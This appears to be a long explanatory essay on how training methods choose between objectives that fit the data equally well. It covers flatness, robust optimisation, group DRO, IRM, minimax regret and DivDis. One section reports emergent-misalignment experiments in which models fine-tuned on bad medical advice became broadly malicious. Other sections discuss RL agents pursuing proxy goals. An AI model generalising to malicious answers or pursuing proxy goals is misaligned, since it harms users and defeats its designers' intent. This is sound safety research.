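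Flatness also depends on which weights represent the function. Suppose a network with weights a and b computes abx, and the right answer is x. With loss ½(ab − 1)², the sharpest curvature at a perfect fit is a² + b². The weights (1, 1) give a curvature of 2 and (10, 0.1) give about 100, though both networks compute the same function. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) cites this problem, which Dinh and others raised in 2017, as a reason to define flatness carefully.

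In some experiments, flatness does help under distribution shift. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that data augmentation leads to flat minima and better robustness when the augmented copies densely cover the area around each training image. Its experiments covered corrupted images, adversarial attacks and changes of domain. Augmentations that left gaps near the original image gave little protection.

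Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether flatness could help an engineer choose among trained models before seeing shifted data. They trained image classifiers of three designs on CIFAR-10 with many settings, then compared dozens of measures on corrupted and perturbed versions of the images. Sharpness and sensitivity to the input were among the best individual measures, but the usefulness of sharpness depended on the network's design and the type of shift.

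They scored a choice by the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on the shifted images. By this score, a model with 80% training accuracy and 60% shifted accuracy would beat one with 99% and 75%, even though it does worse on the shifted images. Their main analysis largely avoids this problem by including only models that fit the training data almost perfectly, but they did not fix the cut-off in advance.

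By contrast, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* reports that weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimisation often led to sharper minima in large experiments, and that these minima could coincide with better generalisation and robustness. In its smaller experiments, a tighter boundary between two classes could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly.

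Harwani's grokking experiments separate the effect of flatness from that of small weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation on its own produced much flatter solutions, but the networks continued to memorise. When it was combined with weight decay, the networks generalised up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data, though each pass took more computation. In the hand-built network, the memorising and generalising solutions have exactly the same total curvature. The rule that multiplies the first and third numbers also has that curvature, so flatness can't distinguish it from the intended rule either.

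The favourable results come from images whose correct labels stay the same when their appearance changes. These results make flatness reasonable to try against blur or noise, but they do not test whether it selects the intended objective when two objectives fit the training data equally well.

### A narrow solution and a general one

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the efficiency and stability of two such solutions in language models. They studied emergent misalignment, which Betley and others reported in 2025. A language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict this.

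Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on about 6,000 examples of subtly bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. "Give bad medical advice" and "be malicious in general" are both solutions that fit the training examples, and with ordinary fine-tuning the model learned the general one.

The narrow solution was difficult to find. The first attempt was to mix the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. Reducing it to a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

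They succeeded by adding a penalty on changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The penalty used the KL divergence, which here measures how much the original and fine-tuned models' probability distributions for the next piece of text differ. For data, they had GPT-4o rewrite each medical question, with its good and bad answers, into a parallel one in another field such as finance. They computed the penalty on a mixture of the rewritten good and bad answers while training the model on the bad medical advice. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

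With weaker penalties, some models also appeared to have no general misalignment, but it emerged when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Those models had learned the general solution, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to affect their answers.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity at a single layer. The other two were adapters, small sets of extra weights, of different sizes. The results were consistent across all three:

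- **Efficiency:** The general solution reached a lower training loss with a smaller norm. Its loss was still lower when they scaled each solution to its best size.
- **Stability:** They mixed random noise into each solution, and the narrow one's training loss rose faster at every noise level.
- **Removing the penalty:** They started from the narrow solution, switched off the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data. The model returned to the general solution.

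They also found that the general solution, relative to its norm, had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. This fits the idea that pretraining makes some concepts easy to learn, although the concept here was harmful.

The general solution's lower training loss means that the two solutions were not exactly tied, so a preference for small or stable solutions was not the only reason training found the general one. One conjecture is that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and occasionally misses one, which adds heavily to the training loss. If it gives the training answer a probability of 0.95 in 98% of cases and 0.001 in the other 2%, its average loss is about 0.19. A general solution that always gives a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, despite doing slightly worse in most cases. But language models are good at recognising medical questions,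 so it isn't clear that such misses happen often enough to explain the difference.

In a 2025 presentation of the work, Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that their measures lacked a strong theoretical basis, that they had not tested whether the measures could predict how a model would generalise, and that they had done no pretraining experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also questions how robust emergent misalignment is. Narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment in its experiments, but the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in answer length explained much of this. Equalising the lengths made repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment possible again. The size and permanence of the effect may therefore depend on details of the dataset, even if the general solution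 is easier to learn.

This preference for broad solutions could also help designers. If "be malicious" is simpler than "be malicious about medicine", then "be honest" may be simpler than "be honest about medicine", and training on honest answers in a few fields might make a model honest in others. The experiments with bad advice don't test this directly. The same preference would spread a broad proxy, such as giving answers that people approve of, as readily as honesty.

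### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how well an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue when several fit its training reward equally well. The agents moved through small mazes and earned reward for reaching an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Some trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

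In the full experiment, Brown and Young tested each of 298 agents in 276 kinds of maze, one for every possible pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first over 100 episodes. The agents had never had to choose between most of these pairs, so their training did not determine what they should do.

Their choices were nevertheless fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and these scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of pairs held out from the fitting. In the 108 agents trained without distractors, they found several regularities:

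- Shape generally influenced later choices more than colour did.
- Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them.
- If both goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature of the second goal.
- Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could considerably change the agent's final preferences.

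Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. In the model, an agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's features. Training raises the value of the goal to a fixed target and divides the increase among the goal's features according to how salient each one is.

For example, set the target to 1 and suppose that shape receives four fifths of any increase and colour one fifth. An agent trained to reach red crosses ends with a value of 0.8 for crosses and 0.2 for red. When it then trains on black crosses, their value already starts at 0.8, so only 0.2 remains to be learned. Crosses gain 0.16 and black gains 0.04. Reversing the order exchanges the values of the two colours:

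| Training order | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If the first agent has to choose between a red ring and a black ring, it will tend to choose the red one, even though its most recent goal was black.

The full version also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had an effect but accounted for little of the variation. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, and all the tasks were mazes.

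### Whether prediction gives control

These results suggest that which of several tied objectives an agent learns is not arbitrary. A designer who knew that shape was more salient than colour could expect an agent trained on red crosses to pursue black crosses over red rings. This prediction would be a useful warning if the designer wanted the agent to pursue red things.

Such predictions may not carry over to another system. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, usually went to a yellow gem rather than a red line, so colour outweighed shape. Brown and Young found the opposite tendency with different objects and a different training setup. A designer would therefore need evidence about the particular system, and gathering it can take a lot of computation. For example, testing 298 agents for 100 episodes in each of 276 kinds of maze takes about 8.2 million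 episodes.

It also requires knowing which features to vary. Brown and Young could build mazes that separated shape from colour because they had defined both themselves. The designers of a language model may not know that a proxy exists, let alone how to describe it.

If designers can reliably predict the result, they can control it, for instance by changing the order of training or making the intended feature more salient. But a team that wanted crosses would have no reason to make the same changes as a team that wanted red things, so the revised procedure is no longer generic.

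## What worst-case training adds

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas robust optimisation minimises the largest loss over a stated set of conditions. If U is the set and L_u(f) is the loss of rule f under condition u, the procedure looks for the rule f that minimises

max over u in U of L_u(f)

The conditions might be small measurement errors, groups of cases, hospitals or game levels. By choosing U, the set of conditions, designers specify which changes the system should withstand. Whether this helps with a tie depends on which conditions they include.

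### Penalties that already protect against small disturbances

Some generic regularisers are equivalent to robust optimisation. The lasso (Tibshirani, 1996) fits a linear model with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) that it gives the same answer as worst-case training against bounded errors in the features. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents this theorem.

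Let A be the table of training inputs, with one column per feature, let y be the list of right answers and let w be the weights. An adversary may add a disturbance δᵢ to column i, as long as its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most cᵢ. Writing Δ for all the disturbances together, Xu and colleagues show that

max over Δ of ‖y − (A + Δ)w‖ = ‖y − Aw‖ + Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|

A disturbance δᵢ changes the predictions by wᵢδᵢ, which has length at most cᵢ|wᵢ|, so the total error can't grow by more than the sum on the right. The adversary can cause that full increase by pointing every disturbance in the direction that most enlarges the existing errors. Minimising the worst case therefore means minimising the error plus a sparsity penalty. The usual lasso squares the error term, but the two versions have the same solutions once the strength of the penalty is adjusted.

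Other limits on the adversary produce other penalties. If the limit applies to the disturbances of all the features together, the penalty is the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is closely related to weight decay. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports a similar result for support vector machines, a type of classifier. So these regularisers do make a model robust, but only to the disturbances in the corresponding set.

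The courier's pricing model shows what such a set leaves out. Suppose the training data are 100 tile parcels whose weight and height figures match, and the adversary can disturb each column by a length of 1, enough for an error of a tenth of a unit on every parcel. Charging by weight alone, by height alone or by any mixture of the two then has a worst-case error of 1. If the limit instead applies to both columns together, the even split has the lowest worst-case error, about 0.71, and prices the duvet at £21, as weight decay did.

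Raising both limits to 38, the difference between the duvet's two figures, would allow a change of that size in a single parcel. The two pure rules would still tie, each with a worst-case error of 38. Unequal limits break the tie. With a limit of 1 for weight and 38 for height, the worst-case error is 1 when charging by weight and 38 when charging by height, so the duvet is charged by weight and costs £2.

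The theorem keeps the right answers fixed while the features change. Setting a limit of 38 on height therefore assumes that a parcel's height can change by 38 cm without affecting its price. A courier that charged by bulk would have set the large limit on weight instead. Xu and colleagues suggest basing the limits on known noise in the features, which for the courier would mean the accuracy of its scales and tape measures. That accuracy does not show whether the courier wants to charge for weight or bulk.

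An exact tie also appears in Xu and colleagues' proof that the lasso is unstable. They copy every feature and add one case where the first copies are all zero, the second copies are not, and the right answer is zero. Putting all the weight on the first copies gives the right answer for this case. If the case is left out of training, putting all the weight on the second copies is equally good in training, and the resulting error on the omitted case can be as large as any the lasso makes on a case whose right answer is zero. One training case in which the copies differ is enough to prevent this.

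### Groups within the training data

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses conditions that differ much more. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assume that people have assigned every training case to a group. The set U contains every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the worst group's loss, and training only has to minimise that loss.

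Their main test used Waterbirds, a dataset they built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

The algorithm gives each group a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

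1. Choose a group at random and draw a training case from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network to reduce the loss on that case, taking a larger step if the group's weight is larger.

For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights, one has a steady loss of 2 and the other 0.5, and η is 0.01. After 100 draws from each, the harder group's weight is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the other's, so it has 82% of the total. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

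With standard settings, however, group DRO often gained little. A large network can classify most images by their background and memorise the roughly 240 exceptions. Its training loss is then close to zero even in the worst group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. The network still fails on new waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues then increased the regularisation until the networks could no longer fit the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds they raised the strength of weight decay from 0.0001 to 1. They ran the same comparison on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark and the smallest group is blond men. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group:

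| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Weight decay and early stopping are generic regularisers, but their effects on the rare groups were opposite depending on what training minimised. Both prevent the network from memorising the exceptions, so it has to make mistakes somewhere. Under ordinary training, it makes them in the rare groups, where they add least to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this by counting the rare groups as much as the common ones. Checking only average accuracy would have missed the damage, since the ordinary network with strong weight decay still scored 95.7% on Waterbirds.

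In the third experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence contradicts another and could use words such as "never" as a shortcut. Strong weight decay did not help, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training stayed at about 66%.

The group labels need not be perfect. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for gender with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% using ordinary training. But someone still had to suspect that gender, or something closely related to it, was the shortcut.

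Later methods needed fewer group labels. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, objects that group DRO needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups. Nguyen's method trains the network's features and its final classifier on separate parts of the data, and it also works when only the validation set has group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model normally, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first model learned the shortcut, its mistakes will tend to be cases where the shortcut fails. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that just balancing the classes, which requires no group labels, can help.

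These methods make better use of exceptions that are already in the data. The label on a waterbird in a forest is "waterbird", so the intended rule fits the training data slightly better than the background rule. If every waterbird had been on water and every landbird on land, two of the four groups would have been empty. The first model in *Just Train Twice* would have made no mistakes that revealed the shortcut, and more weight decay would not have produced any.

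### Predictors that are optimal in every environment

When training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, designers may not know which features are misleading but can look for relationships that stay the same. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which Arjovsky and others proposed in 2019, does this by dividing the predictor into two parts. One part, Φ, turns the input into features, and the other, β, is a linear classifier that uses them. The method requires the same β to be the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment. In practice it minimises the average, over the environments e, of

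R_e + λ‖∇R_e‖²

where R_e is the loss in environment e and ∇R_e is its gradient with respect to β. The gradient is zero when no small change in β would improve the result in that environment.

Suppose an item's shape predicts its label with 85% accuracy in two factories, while its colour predicts it with 95% accuracy in one and 80% in the other. Colour predicts the label correctly 87.5% of the time overall, so a predictor that can use only one feature does better with colour. But the best weight for a feature coded as +1 or −1 is the logarithm of its odds of being right. For shape this is 1.73 in both factories, while for colour it is 2.94 in the first and 1.39 in the second. Because no single weight for colour is best in both factories, IRM penalises its use.

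The method works here because the factories differ in how well colour predicts the label. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both factories, its best weight would be 2.20 in both, and a predictor that used only colour would incur no penalty. That predictor would still fail in a third factory where the colours were reversed.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs. In its model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and d other features relate to it in ways that vary between environments. The learner receives unlimited data from each of E training environments, so a shortage of samples can't explain its failures.

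When the features combine linearly to produce the input, a linear predictor trained with IRM recovers the intended rule if the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of varying features, d. If E is d or less, the solution relies on varying features. A predictor that uses only those features may even have a lower training loss than the intended one. Roughly, each environment imposes one equation on a combination of the varying features, and with at least as many features as equations, some combination will satisfy them all. For complex data such as photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more varying features than training environments.

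For non-linear predictors, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* comes closer to showing an exact tie between the intended predictor and an unintended one. It constructs a predictor that is almost optimal under the IRM penalty and almost identical to the intended one on the training distribution. In an environment sufficiently unlike those in training, this predictor gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained one on nearly all cases, and its accuracy is close to zero if the misleading relationships are reversed. This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. The paper also extends its results to several proposed replacements for IRM, including a penalty on how much the loss varies between environments.

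Experiments gave little reason to expect better results in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine training methods, including IRM, group DRO and ordinary training, on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, holding out one environment at a time for testing and giving each method the same number of hyperparameter trials. Ordinary training, with a modern network and data augmentation, matched or exceeded the best results of the other methods. It also beat earlier published results, for instance reaching 67.5% accuracy against 65.5% on images of household and office objects, but part of that lead may come from the larger network.

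They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. If an engineer tunes a penalty on the test environment, the penalty may get credit for what the tuning achieved.

Koh and colleagues likewise found that IRM, group DRO and a third method generally failed to improve on ordinary training across their ten datasets. The exception was a dataset of online comments, where group DRO raised accuracy for the worst demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. IRM also did well there, but only because their implementation sampled the minority groups more often. The demographic groups in that dataset's test set also appear in its training set. The other test sets included hospitals, cameras, users or periods that were absent from training, so raising accuracy on the worst training group did not necessarily raise it on the new ones.

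The two benchmarks date from 2020 and 2021 and used networks of that period, so they are weak evidence about how the methods would rank on the larger pretrained models of 2026. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results, however, don't depend on network size.

### Minimax regret

When an agent trains in a simulator, the training procedure can search for difficult situations by itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), studies agents that train on many levels of a simple game. An agent's regret in a level is the best expected return achievable there minus the agent's own expected return.

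A minimax-regret agent minimises its largest expected regret across all mixtures of levels. In the analysis, a level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does noticeably worse on the true goal than the best possible policy.

High regret is a better criterion than low return for choosing worst-case levels. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching the cheese in a maze, but a wall surrounds the cheese. Every policy earns zero, so an adversary looking for low return could choose this level forever and teach the agent nothing. Regret is also zero, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary looking for high regret will choose another level.

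The contrast with ordinary training depends on how rare the distinguishing levels are. Let α be their share of the training levels and ε the amount by which the agent may fall short of the best average return, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, then by the first theorem some policy counts as successful in training yet pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where it does substantially worse on the true goal than it could.

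The second theorem concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Its proof is short when the agent can see which level it is in. One policy could then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε under every mixture of levels, including the deployment distribution. Minimax-regret training would reject a policy that loses a full point in every distinguishing level, however rare those levels are in training, because an adversary can choose those levels every time, which makes the policy's worst-case regret 1.

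The experiments tested whether real training methods come close to this ideal. In two of the three games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze:

- In "Cheese in the Corner", the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner.
- In "Cheese on a Dish", the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.

In the third, the agent collects keys to open chests and may learn to value the keys for their own sake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%.

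With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner and key games kept pursuing the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had greatly reduced the failures in CoinRun with 2%, so the share required varies considerably between tasks.

The regret-based methods keep a store of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them repeatedly. The simpler method can only store levels drawn from the training distribution, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner game, every regret-based method learned to find the cheese when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. When a separate program gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share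 of distinguishing levels above zero.

Without that program, the methods estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. This worked poorly in the key game, where distinguishing levels contain few chests and the agent rarely does well by chance. Its best past return was therefore low, and so was its estimated regret, even when a better policy could have earned much more. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

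When no training level distinguished the proxy goal from the intended one, replaying levels or making the usual edits could not help, because those edits never produced a level that did. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. The designers had to allow a wide enough range of edits, but they didn't have to know about the proxy goal. This is an advantage over group DRO, which requires somebody to suspect the shortcut first.

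The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels it finds. This holds in the mazes, because the program that gives the reward has access to the cheese's location. But the engineer in Friedl and colleagues' example can't detect subtle faults in code, and so would give the wrong reward in exactly the cases that matter. An honest system would then appear to have high regret on code with subtle faults, so the adversary would choose more of it, and training would push the system towards repeating the engineer's mistakes.

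### What the set has to contain

Suppose that two rules f and g have the same loss under every condition in U. Then

L_u(f) = L_u(g) for every u in U, so max over u of L_u(f) = max over u of L_u(g)

Worst-case training can't separate objectives that tie on every situation in U, however large U is or however the adversary searches it. It can favour the intended objective only if U contains a situation that distinguishes the objectives and the training signal there is correct. The mazes with edited cheese positions meet both requirements. Small errors in the courier's measurements meet neither, and a hundred hospitals that all have the same misleading feature fail the first.

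Worst-case training can fail even when the data include correctly labelled cases that distinguish the right rule from the alternatives. Waterbirds contained such cases, but the networks memorised them until Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularisation. The regularisation could help the worst group because the labels already determined which rule was right.

Designers who don't know which of two intentions is right might train for the worst case over both. For the courier's duvet, that leads to £21, the same compromise that weight decay produced. In CoinRun, if one team wanted the coin and another the end of the level, an agent able to reach only one of them could do no better in the worst case than choose each half the time. Such a compromise limits the damage but gives the agent no information about which team it is working for.

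## Examples and questions that separate tied objectives

One invoice in a white envelope would separate the clerk's two rules, as long as the colleague showed which tray it belonged in. A new case separates tied objectives only if they require different behaviour in that case and somebody knows which behaviour is right. The CoinRun levels in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin met both conditions. A stress test that only shows two predictors disagreeing meets just the first. Safety examples mixed into fine-tuning data break a tie only if at least one of them meets both conditions.

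### Sixteen rules and four letters

Suppose sixteen features always occurred together in the week's accounts post: a brown envelope, an invoice, a typed address, a second-class stamp and twelve others. The clerk has sixteen candidate rules, one for each feature. Four test letters are enough to find the right one. Each feature gets a different four-digit binary number, from 0000 to 1111. The first letter has only the features whose first digit is 1, the second has only those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The colleague sorts the letters, and the clerk writes 1 for each letter put in the accounts tray and 0 for each letter put in any other. The four digits, in order, are the number of the feature that matters.

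Each letter halves the number of remaining candidates, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. At this rate, 20 letters could separate a million candidates. This depends on being able to combine the features freely in each letter. If each letter could have only one feature, finding the right rule could take 15 letters.

It also depends on the answers. If the colleague gets 5% of answers wrong, all four answers are right only 81% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 97% if the mistakes are independent. Repetition doesn't help with someone who always makes the same mistake, like the engineer in Friedl and colleagues' example who overlooks subtle faults in code.

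Random collection needs far more cases. If a distinguishing situation has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 random cases all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 cases, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000. If there are ten ties, each with a different distinguishing situation of this frequency, 10,000 random cases have about a 1% chance of including all ten situations.

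### Training several candidates and choosing one

To design the four letters, somebody had to know what the sixteen candidates were. Lee and colleagues designed Diversify and Disambiguate, or DivDis, to find candidates automatically. It uses labelled training data and unlabelled target data, which come from the conditions of deployment. In their running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a predictor could recognise either the animal or the background. The method has five steps:

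1. Build a network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads.
2. Train every head to label the training photographs correctly.
3. At the same time, penalise each pair of heads if their answers on the target photographs are statistically dependent.
4. Rank the target photographs by how much the heads disagree, and ask a person to label the top few.
5. Keep the head that gets most of these right.

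The penalty in step 3 is the mutual information between the two heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

The sum covers every pair of answers a and b. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could reverse the other's answer on every target photograph while still using only the background. Two heads that always disagree have as much mutual information as two that always agree. If cows and camels are equally common on grass and sand in the target photographs, a head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds have no mutual information. A head that labelled every target photograph "cow" would also have no mutual information with any other head, so an optional second penalty keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix.

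The first three steps use information about deployment but none about what the designers want. A team that wanted to recognise backgrounds could train the same heads. The two teams would get different predictors only after each labelled a photograph of a cow in the desert.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on versions of standard datasets from which they had removed every exception to the shortcut. In their version of Waterbirds, all the waterbirds in training are on water and all the landbirds on land. The table also covers the sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues used, where words such as "never" are the shortcut. The figures are accuracy on the worst group:

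| Method | Birds | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 22.8% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 26.5% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| DivDis, two heads and 16 target labels | 82.4% | 71.5% |

The other methods were bound to do poorly, since they need exceptions in the training data and had no access to the target data. Two comparisons are fairer. On the bird photographs, DivDis with 4 target labels outperformed two methods that learned directly from 128. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and used target labels to choose between them, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned the background, so neither was a good choice.

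The gains were smaller on naturally collected data. DivDis reached 90.4% on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled slides. Lee and colleagues also tried chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show a drain that doctors had inserted as treatment. A useful predictor should find the condition in patients without a drain. DivDis raised the score for these patients from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

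How many labels does the choice require? For N heads, if the best has an error rate lower than the next best by Δ, Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2(ln 2N + ln 1/δ) / Δ²

labels of random target cases are enough to pick it with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads and a 95% chance of success, that comes to 98 labels if the gap is 30 percentage points and 877 if it is 10. The number of heads matters much less, since going from two heads to sixteen at the larger gap raises 98 to only 144. Choosing the cases on which the heads disagree is cheaper still. With images that combined a digit and a vehicle, one such label was enough, whereas random selection worked with 32.

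### Candidates that rely on different features

*Predicting is not Understanding* makes its predictors differ in another way. It trains several networks and, for each training image, compares how their outputs respond to small changes in the pixels. For two networks f and g, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x))

The penalty is zero when the changes that most affect one network's answer don't affect the other's. On its own, it produced networks that each depended on a few isolated pixels, which satisfies the formula but is useless. A second penalty therefore discourages sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. Estimating which changes do occur requires unlabelled images, ideally of the kind expected in deployment.

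One test compares the methods on images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile is enough to predict the label. A model trained in the ordinary way uses only the handwritten digit and does no better than chance when another tile determines the answer. The table gives the accuracy of the best candidate for each tile, assuming that somebody correctly picks that candidate. The two sets of experiments differed in some details.

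| Tile that determines the answer | DivDis, four heads | *Predicting is not Understanding*, eight networks | Training directly on that tile's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 75.1% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | 66.1% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 53.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

If the designers wanted a predictor of vehicles, DivDis with four heads would not have produced it. Its best candidate scores 53.4% on vehicles, barely above guessing. More labels would not help, because they can only be used to choose among the candidates, and all of them miss the intended rule. The designers could see this omission because they knew about all four tiles, but with real data they would not know how many features to look for.

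On Camelyon17, *Predicting is not Understanding* retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Its best predictors averaged 82.5% accuracy on a new hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training, so the network had already extracted useful features that its original last layer did not use. But the best predictor for one new hospital was typically not the best for another, and the figures again depend on picking the best one every time. A labelled sample of fewer than 1,000 images from the new hospital would have made that choice easy, since accuracy on the sample correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

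Both methods also need the unlabelled data to contain the right variation. If all the letters with invoices in the target data have brown envelopes, and no others do, there is no letter on which DivDis's envelope head and invoice head could disagree.

An agent described in *CoinRun* (2023) seems to need no labels. After training on ordinary levels, it kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere and it received no information about reward. It then went back for the coin where a standard agent got stuck. But the method would have produced the same agent for a team that wanted it to reach the end of the level. The result is encouraging about which objective the method selects in this game, but using the method still means assuming that people want that objective.

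### Asking a person about the reward

An agent can also ask questions by choosing which options to offer a person. The assistant that booked flights for Alice wrongly inferred that she liked expensive ones. Her true weights were −1 per unit of cost and −5 per stop. Suppose the assistant offers her a direct flight and an otherwise identical one that has a stop but costs 8 units less. She takes the cheaper flight, which she would never do under the assistant's weights, so this one question exposes the error. She then refuses a stop that saves 4 units and accepts one that saves 6. After these three questions, the assistant knows that avoiding a stop is worth between 4 and 6 units to her.

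*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) turns this kind of search into a general algorithm. The person attaches a hidden value between −1 and 1 to each state. The agent adds a known bonus and observes whether the person stays in the state or leaves for one worth zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so seven demonstrations fix every value to within 0.01, however many states there are. This requires each demonstration to show what the person would do from every state.

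Usually an agent can't choose its tasks so freely. In Amin and colleagues' second setting, the tasks arrive in any order. The agent proposes a policy for each, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The agent keeps a region of rewards that fit everything so far and acts on the reward at its centre. Every mistake rules out the half of the region on one side of the centre. With d unknown values, the proof limits the total number of mistakes to

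2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

For ten values and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 1,065. Every mistake counts equally toward it, so it offers little reassurance if a single mistake could be disastrous.

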